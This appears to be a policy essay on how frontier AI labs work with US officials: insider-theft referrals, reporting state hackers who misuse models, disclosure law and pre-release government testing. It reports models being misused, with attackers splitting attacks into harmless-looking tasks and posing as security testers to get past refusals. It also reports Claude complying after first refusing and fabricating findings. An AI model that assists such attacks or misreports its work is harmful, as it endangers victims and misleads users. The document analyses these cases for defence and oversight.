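A lab can hand over some material voluntarily and ask for a subpoena or warrant for the rest. Asking for one isn't hostile, because it gives the lab legal cover to disclose data about employees or customers and puts the limits of the government's request in writing. Grand jury secrecy rules may restrict how officials use subpoenaed material, but they let prosecutors pass counterintelligence information to intelligence and national security officials.

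The lab should settle these limits with the prosecutor as well as the agent, since agents don't decide what evidence goes to court. Starting with a narrow offer is easier than trying to get documents back:

| What investigators may want | What it could reveal about the lab | A narrower first offer |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Names of unreleased models and internal projects | The suspect's activity between two dates |
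| A copy of a work laptop | Research code and plans | Files the suspect copied or sent |
| Interviews with researchers | What the team is building next | Questions about the suspect's role and access, with the lab's lawyer present |
| An account of what the thief took | Which ideas the lab values most | General categories first, with details under a written confidentiality agreement |
| Building plans and camera footage | Gaps in physical security | Footage of the relevant rooms and days |

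### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 referral is the best public example of a frontier lab reporting a suspected insider to the FBI. On September 30, a company team that searches for listening devices found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room and concealed with a piece of toilet paper (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). OpenAI estimated that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The company used its own AI models to study the recorder and identify a suspect, and it contacted the FBI.

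ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, so OpenAI added one. On October 5 the camera filmed an engineer entering the room, which he was not authorized to use, and looking behind the television. By then the recorder was gone. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays prosecutors' account that OpenAI security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder. If agents had asked the staff to open the bag, defense lawyers could argue that the government had searched it without a warrant.

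Forlini treats the October 5 visit as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI said that at some point between September 30 and October 9 it restricted the engineer's access to systems and parts of the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It looks bad that a suspect could still enter that room five days after the discovery, but his visit gave the FBI some of its clearest evidence, so someone may have left him that access on purpose. OpenAI did agree with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disrupting the investigation.

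The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day. On October 13 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum prison sentence of five years. Prosecutors allege that he asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. They also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research a recorder that would start when people spoke and encrypt its recordings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), which cited CNBC.

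This charge has an advantage for OpenAI because prosecutors must prove that he illegally recorded conversations or tried to, but not that anything said in the room was a trade secret.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement didn't cover conversations or other documents, which the later allegations concern. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. A CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) adds that prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. OpenAI had no power to search that computer itself. Prosecutors say the files include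 dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many with discussions of "what may be trade secrets". If he was recording throughout September, he must have made some of these before the conference-room recorder went in.

No one has shown that he made the recordings for a foreign government. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the United States after the arrest. Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) also reports the defense's explanation that he had bought the family one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bond. These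 contacts are good evidence that he might flee, but much weaker evidence about whom the recordings were for.

Judge Alex Tse denied him bail on October 19 but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point. Prosecutors filed a motion the next day to put him back in custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they would argue the motion on December 3.

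The dates support calling early. The engineer had a flight booked for October 12, three days after his arrest. If OpenAI had spent two weeks investigating alone, he would probably have been in Saudi Arabia, guilty or not, and agents might never have got his computer.

The lab also has little control over how officials present the case after a referral. In the U.S. Department of Justice announcement, Clayton used the arrest to promote the president's new SI Force and talked about foreign threats, although prosecutors hadn't charged anyone with spying. Many people will remember this as a spy case whatever the court decides.

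### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

OpenAI didn't disclose an earlier intrusion to the FBI or the public, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. A hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't disclose the intrusion more widely because, they reasoned, the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

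The executives may have been right that the hacker did not work for a state. But a company has limited means of checking this, and the FBI could have compared the traces with those from other break-ins. The executives seem to have put customer data above technical know-how, an odd priority for a lab whose training methods are among its most valuable property. Keeping quiet spared OpenAI bad publicity for about fifteen months, but it then had to explain both the break-in and its silence.

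### The Google trade-secrets case

Google's case reached a verdict. In March 2024, a grand jury indicted a former Google engineer on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 500. He pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

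Google questioned him in December 2023 about a more recent upload. He said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only later that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. A lab should therefore search the full logs before it interviews a suspect, because the interview reveals what the lab knows. Google said it quickly referred the case after investigating. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

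Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The verdict came two years after the search, so a lab that refers such a case can expect its engineers and security staff to spend a lot of time helping prosecutors. His lawyers had argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected that argument, but Google still had to defend in public its decision to give so many employees access.

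### What the FBI learned about the labs

The FBI learned a great deal about one part of Google's work from its investigation there, but it would have learned little about what the company's next model could do. The stolen files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, and prosecutors needed Google's help to explain why the information was valuable. They also learned about weaknesses in Google's security. A colleague had allegedly scanned the engineer's badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

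OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in when it happened. The New York Times reported a year later that a hacker had been able to reach a forum where employees discussed sensitive designs, but by then the evidence was old.

The 2026 case could give investigators the most direct view of a lab's plans. They know how OpenAI protected its executive conference room and what leaders discussed there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the topics included research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with government. More importantly, investigators have the audio files from the engineer's computer. Someone on the government's side must have reviewed at least some of them to say they may contain trade secrets. An agent who listens to a month of such meetings might hear things that OpenAI would never put in a capability briefing.

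The recordings are a by-product of a criminal case, and there's no public evidence that the FBI has used them to study OpenAI's progress. But a lab in this position should ask early who will listen to the recordings and whether anyone will share them outside the case team. It should also ask for a filter team, a separate group of officials who remove conversations with the company's lawyers before the investigators hear them. The lab can ask for the same screening of technical material unrelated to the charge, though prosecutors have less reason to agree.

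## Telling governments about state hackers who misuse a lab's models

Unlike in an insider case, the lab is not the victim when foreign state hackers use its model to break into a ministry, but it may be the only outsider that knows. The hackers enter their targets, plans and stolen files into a service that keeps records, so the lab can see parts of the operation that an intelligence agency would normally have to intercept.

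Labs have published cases like this since February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

### From a suspicious request to a named state

Detection usually starts with classifiers, automated filters that flag requests or answers that look like hacking, weapons work or surveillance. A single request rarely identifies a hacker, because security engineers also scan networks, for example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian hacker whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The hacker got further by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces across smaller sessions.

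Outside tips also help labs detect misuse. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after OpenAI reported repeat offenders on its own platform.

Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. They can compare login addresses, working hours, reused files and the wording of prompts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so banning one of them would hardly have slowed him down.

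Account records can also point to the wrong person. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. If Anthropic had passed the account holders' names to the police, it would have reported the victims.

The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts. Language, targets and infrastructure all help, as do the users' own mistakes. For example, Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Anthropic no longer treats an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign that a state is behind it, because AI lets lone criminals run operations that used to take a skilled team.

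Labs rate their confidence as high, medium or low, a practice borrowed from intelligence agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It had medium confidence that a contractor with Chinese government clients ran a system for monitoring dissidents. In a third case, someone used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and Anthropic had low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a Chinese security agency acting directly. The low rating applied only to that question, since Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government. An official who receives a confidence level should ask which claim it applies to.

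A lab can know a lot about hackers without knowing who they work for. Anthropic identified two members of one espionage group as undergraduates in Hunan, and knew that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign governments' networks but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. An agency with intercepts might be able to tell the lab whether anyone gave the students orders, so the lab has a good reason to ask before it publishes.

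### Banning, warning and publishing

Banning an account stops the hackers from using it, but also stops the lab from seeing what they do next. An agency may therefore want the lab to leave the account open and watch it. The lab would then be knowingly serving the hackers while they attack someone. Courts might also treat monitoring done at the FBI's request as a government search, as they might if the FBI asked someone to search a suspect's laptop. A lab should probably refuse unless a court has ordered the monitoring.

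Banning an account can come too late to stop the misuse. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic concedes that closing the account didn't affect the finished platform, because it runs on local models.

A lab should warn victims before it has decided who attacked them, since they have to remove the intruder whoever it is. In one criminal case in the Anthropic report, hackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a same-day warning would have arrived after the break-in, although it could have limited the damage.

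Publication comes much later. The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted as far back as December 2025, so only the private warning is likely to be of much use to an agency that wants to catch hackers at work.

### The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002.

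The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which had information about the whole attack. A human operator chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it, which took one to four hours in Anthropic's example. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

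Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It didn't explain how it weighed a routine network scan against a decision to steal a database. The number is a reasonable sign that people were mostly supervising, but it isn't a measurement. Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

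Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. It did not say which authorities it worked with or what it gave them.

Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont in Britain, complained that the report gave defenders almost nothing to search for. It lists no server addresses, domain names or file fingerprints, so a company that feared it was among the 30 targets couldn't have used it to check its own logs. It also doesn't give the evidence for blaming China.

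According to Anthropic's report, the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so there was little unusual malware to fingerprint. But they must have used servers, and Anthropic could have listed some of them. It may have done so privately, since it says it shared information with affected organizations and industry partners. Private sharing avoids tipping off the hackers, but it leaves everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account. That matters here because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the case. It ended the report by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defense.

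A better reply is that many of the cases in Anthropic's later report, from September 2026, come with tables of attackers' internet addresses, domains or Telegram accounts. Some of the report's other tables, such as one of hashtags that a surveillance company tracked, wouldn't help anyone defend a network.

Such lists also go out of date faster than they used to. A Russian espionage group in the same report had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Against such a group, a description of how the hackers behave may stay useful longer than a list of their files.

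### The 2026 reports compared

The companies' reports count different things, so the totals say little about whose models state hackers misuse most.

| Company | Latest report | Operations | Who was behind them | What the company did with the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | At least 39 groups, including criminals and private firms | States include China, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates | Told authorities and industry "where appropriate"; says in a few cases that it told governments |
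| OpenAI | October 2026 | Two, both propaganda | Russia and Iran | Told the relevant authorities about both |
| Google | November 2026 | No comparable total; the main case is one automated attack | Russian-speaking hackers | In its September cases, disabled accounts and improved safeguards |

The Anthropic total comes from Malpedia's index entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The entry lists 37 group labels from the September report but omits two others that the report describes.

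OpenAI has moved toward shorter reports on one or two operations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of accounts, both probably from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August and described a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers the October report, in which the Russian operation ran another front organization, this time in Latin America. All five operations were propaganda, so these reports contain little about state hackers, although the same team would presumably handle both.

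Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities. That wording does not specify which country's authorities received the information or whether they got account details or a summary.

Google can see more of what happens to the victims. According to CyberInsider, its threat reports draw on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, as well as on its own platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers attackers' use of other companies' AI tools. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools in its main November case sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces. "Russian-speaking" describes the hackers'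 language, so an agency shouldn't attribute that case to the Russian government. Google's May report did name states, which Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* lists as China, North Korea and Russia.

SecurityBrief US reports that in September Google disabled accounts and other assets tied to several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. Google took these steps on its own platform, and they don't show what, if anything, it told an agency.

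Microsoft and Anthropic each had information the other lacked about a method of stealing data from hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Microsoft makes the operating system and runs the email service that many state hackers attack, so it can study an operation without seeing any prompts. In July 2026 it described the method, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian group using Claude had used the same method. Anthropic found the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

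### What US law lets a lab volunteer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies may disclose about the communications they carry or store for the public. Courts haven't clearly settled how it applies to chatbots. A lab that processes customers' prompts looks a lot like what the Act calls a remote computing service. A lab whose terms let it use chats for other purposes, such as training, might argue that some of the protections don't apply, but it would be safer to assume that they do.

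Where the Act applies, a lab can't share the contents of chats with anyone, or account records with a federal, state or local agency, unless an exception fits. Four exceptions matter most here.

- **Emergencies.** A lab may disclose relevant chats and records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also decline.
- **Protecting the lab.** A lab may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This fits fraudulent accounts and attempts to get around a ban fairly well. It fits less well if a paying customer uses an honest account to hack someone else.
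- **Consent.** If a thief has used a customer's stolen key, the customer can probably agree to let the lab disclose what the thief did with it.
- **Accidental discovery.** A lab may give police chats that it came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime. A lab that scans for misuse would struggle to call its findings inadvertent.

Most state hacking isn't an emergency in this sense. Copying a ministry's mailboxes, for example, harms national security but doesn't usually put anyone in immediate physical danger. There is a stronger case for calling it an emergency when an Iran-linked user compiles rosters of US personnel and tracks ships to recommend naval targets. Anthropic shared threat intelligence about such a user with government authorities, though its description of the case doesn't mention a legal basis. The case is weaker for a cluster of accounts, probably from China,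 in OpenAI's February 2026 report. According to CyberScoop, the accounts were used to ask ChatGPT about US persons, forums and the locations of federal buildings. Those questions could be the start of something dangerous, but they don't by themselves show that anyone is about to get hurt.

If no exception fits, the agency needs legal process:

| What the agency wants | What it normally needs |
|---|---|
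| Name, payment method, login times and internet addresses | A subpoena |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts |
| Prompts, answers and uploaded files | A search warrant |

In national security cases, the FBI can also demand some subscriber information by letter without a judge's approval, and the foreign intelligence court can order the disclosure of more.

While the 2015 information-sharing act is in force, a lab can send technical indicators to the government despite these limits, after removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It can also describe a method of attack without identifying any customer.

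Suppose hackers are using a model to copy a US defense contractor's email. The lab can warn the contractor and send CISA and the FBI the hackers' server address and a description of their method. It preserves the chats and tells the FBI that releasing them would require a warrant. If the chats reveal a plan to shut down a hospital's power that night, the lab can send the relevant ones immediately.

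The Act's restriction on sharing account records applies only to American agencies, so a lab is freer to give a hacker's login addresses to a rival lab or a foreign government than to the FBI. Foreign privacy laws may still prevent this. The Act also bars sharing the contents of chats with rival labs and governments, including foreign ones, so a US lab couldn't rely on British law alone to hand a user's prompts to GCHQ. However, a data-access agreement between the US and the UK lets British authorities send some orders directly to American providers.

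### The objection about warrants

The main objection to voluntary sharing, which civil-liberties groups raised when Congress debated the 2015 act, is that it gives the government the benefit of a mass search without a warrant. No judge would let the FBI read everyone's chats in search of suspects. A lab's filters already do something close to that, because the terms of service permit it, and the lab can then volunteer what it finds. The user may never find out, and there is no order to challenge in court.

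Officials can't ask a judge for a warrant to search an account they have never heard of, so someone has to give them the first tip. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict searches that a company makes for its own reasons, and a lab has plenty of reasons to look for hackers. Foreign spies working abroad generally can't claim the amendment's protection.

That answer works for a short tip about a foreign intelligence service, but it is much weaker for other people whose information is in the same records, such as the owner of a stolen key or the victims whose mail the hackers uploaded. Attribution can also be wrong, and a security researcher who tests attacks can look much like a hacker. The objection gets stronger again if officials start suggesting what the lab should search for.

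A lab can deal with much of this by sharing indicators and methods first and withholding chats until it receives a warrant. It could also publish how many times a year it volunteers user data to governments, and under which exception. Outsiders could then tell whether use of the emergency exception remained rare.

### What officials learn about foreign operations

The hackers' own documents are often the most valuable material. In the October case, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Those reports show an agency what the operation was meant to achieve and what the operators believed it had achieved. Operators have good reason to exaggerate to their superiors, so claims of success need checking.

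One account can expose a large organization. OpenAI found an account linked to a Chinese operation that, according to CyberScoop, employed hundreds of people and ran thousands of fake accounts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN (2026) that the case showed how China's government carries out surveillance and information control day to day.

Some cases bear directly on military planning. Anthropic watched a Chinese defense researcher build software for jamming radars and choosing which air defenses to suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. An analyst who follows the Taiwan Strait would want to know about the simulation, even though it isn't a war plan. The Russian espionage group stole a drone vision system's complete software kit and spent several days taking it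 apart. If Ukraine's allies knew about the theft, they would know which designs they should assume Russia has.

Each lab sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that hackers and propagandists may use different models at different stages of their work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. The labs' records therefore probably overrepresent careless and moderately skilled attackers.

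### What officials learn about the models

Misuse reports also show what models can do for people trying hard to cause damage. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described attackers who fitted AI into their existing work "rather than building new workflows around AI". By September 2026, Anthropic was describing workflows that ran with little supervision. The students in Hunan had one that studied network equipment and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. This evidence from outside a laboratory can help officials judge how fast hacking abilities are improving.

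This evidence is mostly about older or weaker models, though. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable Fable and Mythos models in the period. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that all the surveillance cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. In the hacking cases, Anthropic names those model families but not the versions, so readers can't tell which release first had a particular skill.

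Officials may learn more about safeguards when a lab discloses how they failed. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to prepare one Chinese police report on suppressing dissent but complied when the user asked again, and that in another case it complied across many sessions. A lab might prefer to leave such failures out of a capability briefing, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them.

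None of this reveals what the lab is training now. The September report comes closest when it describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way into a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. An agency learns from this that criminals want the unreleased model, but not what it can do.

### What the lab decides

A lab finds the kinds of misuse that it has built filters and hired investigators to find. Anthropic's September 2026 report adds conventional weapons work as a new category and covers six cases. Users may have started this work recently, or Anthropic may have only recently started looking for it, so an agency that reads the new cases as a rise in misuse could be seeing a change in the lab's staffing instead.

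The lab also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Its first year of threat intelligence drew on data from 832 accounts, and according to Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. The published case studies cover a small part of that activity, and only the lab knows what it left out.

Labs also choose whether to name a state. Anthropic's report names officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close US partner, and an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, so it doesn't neatly fit the suspicion that a lab selling to the US government might name only US rivals. But its account of the Iranian naval case mentions telling a government, while its account of the Emirati case mentions sharing indicators with industry partners but not telling any government. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the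 difference, or may simply have described the two cases differently.

An agency can't make a lab explain such choices, but it can ask for figures that don't identify anyone: how many accounts the lab closed over suspected state links, how many it reported to a government, and how many leads it dropped for lack of staff. The last figure would be the most useful and the hardest to get, since it shows how much the lab might be missing.

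## Giving agencies access to models before release

Misuse reports nearly always concern models that labs have already released. To learn before release what a model can do, officials have to try it themselves, and labs can give them access in several ways.

The simplest way to give an agency access is through an interface that lets testers send prompts to the lab's servers and read the answers, much as a customer would. The weights never leave the lab, but the lab can normally log every prompt, which is a problem for an agency whose test questions draw on secret hacking methods. The agency can keep its questions private by running a copy of the model on a classified system, but then it has to protect the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract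 attackers.

The lab also decides how many safeguards to leave on.

| What the lab provides | What testers can find out | Main risk to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, safeguards on | How the public version will behave | Small |
| Interface, safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Someone steals a tester's login |
| A copy on a classified system | How it does on secret tests | Someone steals the weights from the government |
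| Weights that testers may inspect and retrain | What a thief could turn the model into | The same, and officials learn its size and design |

### The CAISI agreements

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the two older partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The announcement doesn't explain how the two labs' terms changed.

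Meta still had no agreement in late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

CAISI runs the evaluations, and specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether any lab hands over weights or how long testers keep their access, so a lab negotiating its own agreement can't assume there is a standard arrangement.

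After the June order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. Labs can still get their own results privately, but outsiders have lost one of the few ways to check what the testers found.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump nearly signed a version of Executive Order 14409 in May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House canceled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it. The June order cut that to 30 days.

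Section 3 contains the provisions on early access. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the text.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that NIST has only a consulting role. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a benchmark that companies may use to assess their own models. But under the order, agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and a lab without cleared staff probably couldn't run a classified test anyway.

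The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into networks probably wouldn't reach the threshold. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that defining a covered model is the order's most important provision and the hardest to carry out. One difficulty is that a model's score depends on the test conditions. The same model might fail to break into a network on a single attempt but succeed once in fifty tries, or succeed only when testers give it better tools.

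The threshold is also secret, according to The Next Web. A lab may therefore have to ask whether its model is covered, which would tell the NSA that the lab has a model that might be.

Under the executive order, a lab can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so two days would comply. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the public may wait longer than 30 days, since the lab typically releases the model more widely only after its partners have used it. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to a separate framework.

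The lab and the government choose trusted partners together. The aim is to let organizations such as power companies use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before hackers get a similar one.

**The bar on licensing.** Section 3 of the order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. Just Security argues that the president would have needed a statute to create such a scheme lawfully, either a new one or an existing one, which the order doesn't invoke. If so, the clause mostly disclaims a power he didn't have. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still calls the system de facto licensing.

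### The framework nobody can read

Officials had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework. They completed the framework on time, a White House official told Semafor. It is a seven-page Word document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The White House showed the framework to a small group of companies in early August, and Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed to the arrangement. They couldn't scan or photograph the final text. The companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but they are relying largely on memory for the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A lab in this position should write down its understanding of the terms and ask the government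 to confirm it before sending anything. That record should include where officials will keep the model, when they will delete it and which agencies will see the results.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed at the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) quotes without naming:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the lab keeps its weights private, and has state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of those terms.
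- Agencies would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and keep detailed logs of who did.
- Officials from several agencies would do the reviewing.

The references to storage suggest that the government expects to hold copies of some models, but officials could also be describing secure rooms from which testers access a lab's servers.

By September, companies still didn't know how to start the process, who would review their models, or exactly which models counted. One of Axios's sources summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI, which talks to the White House constantly, but it works badly for a smaller lab. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings wouldn't volunteer because they knew too little.

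The framework excludes open models, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to them. There is a good case for doing so, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Britain didn't respond when Axios asked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). A lab that also gives models to the UK's AI Security Institute should settle this with US officials first.

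### What the government has withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order set up. In September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. They revealed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

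On October 30 the government said it was withholding all 30 records (60 pages) it had found in response to a narrowed request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No court appears to have ruled on it.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, but in August an official had told reporters that the framework wasn't classified and that the White House simply didn't want to broadcast it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the June order calls for classifying only the benchmark. That is a fair reading, though officials can classify a document without an order requiring it. The government also cited the 2015 information-sharing act,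 which protects technical facts about threats and defenses but doesn't obviously cover rules for testing models.

Agencies have good security reasons to hide the test questions, since a lab could train its model to do badly on them. Those reasons don't explain why a lab can't keep a copy of the rules it has agreed to follow.

The government's list of withheld records is more informative than the redacted pages. It includes 28 records, nearly all emails, telling labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The records date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government also says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. If labs supplied those lists, officials have learned who some of the labs' customers are, which they could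 not learn by testing a model.

### From finished training to release

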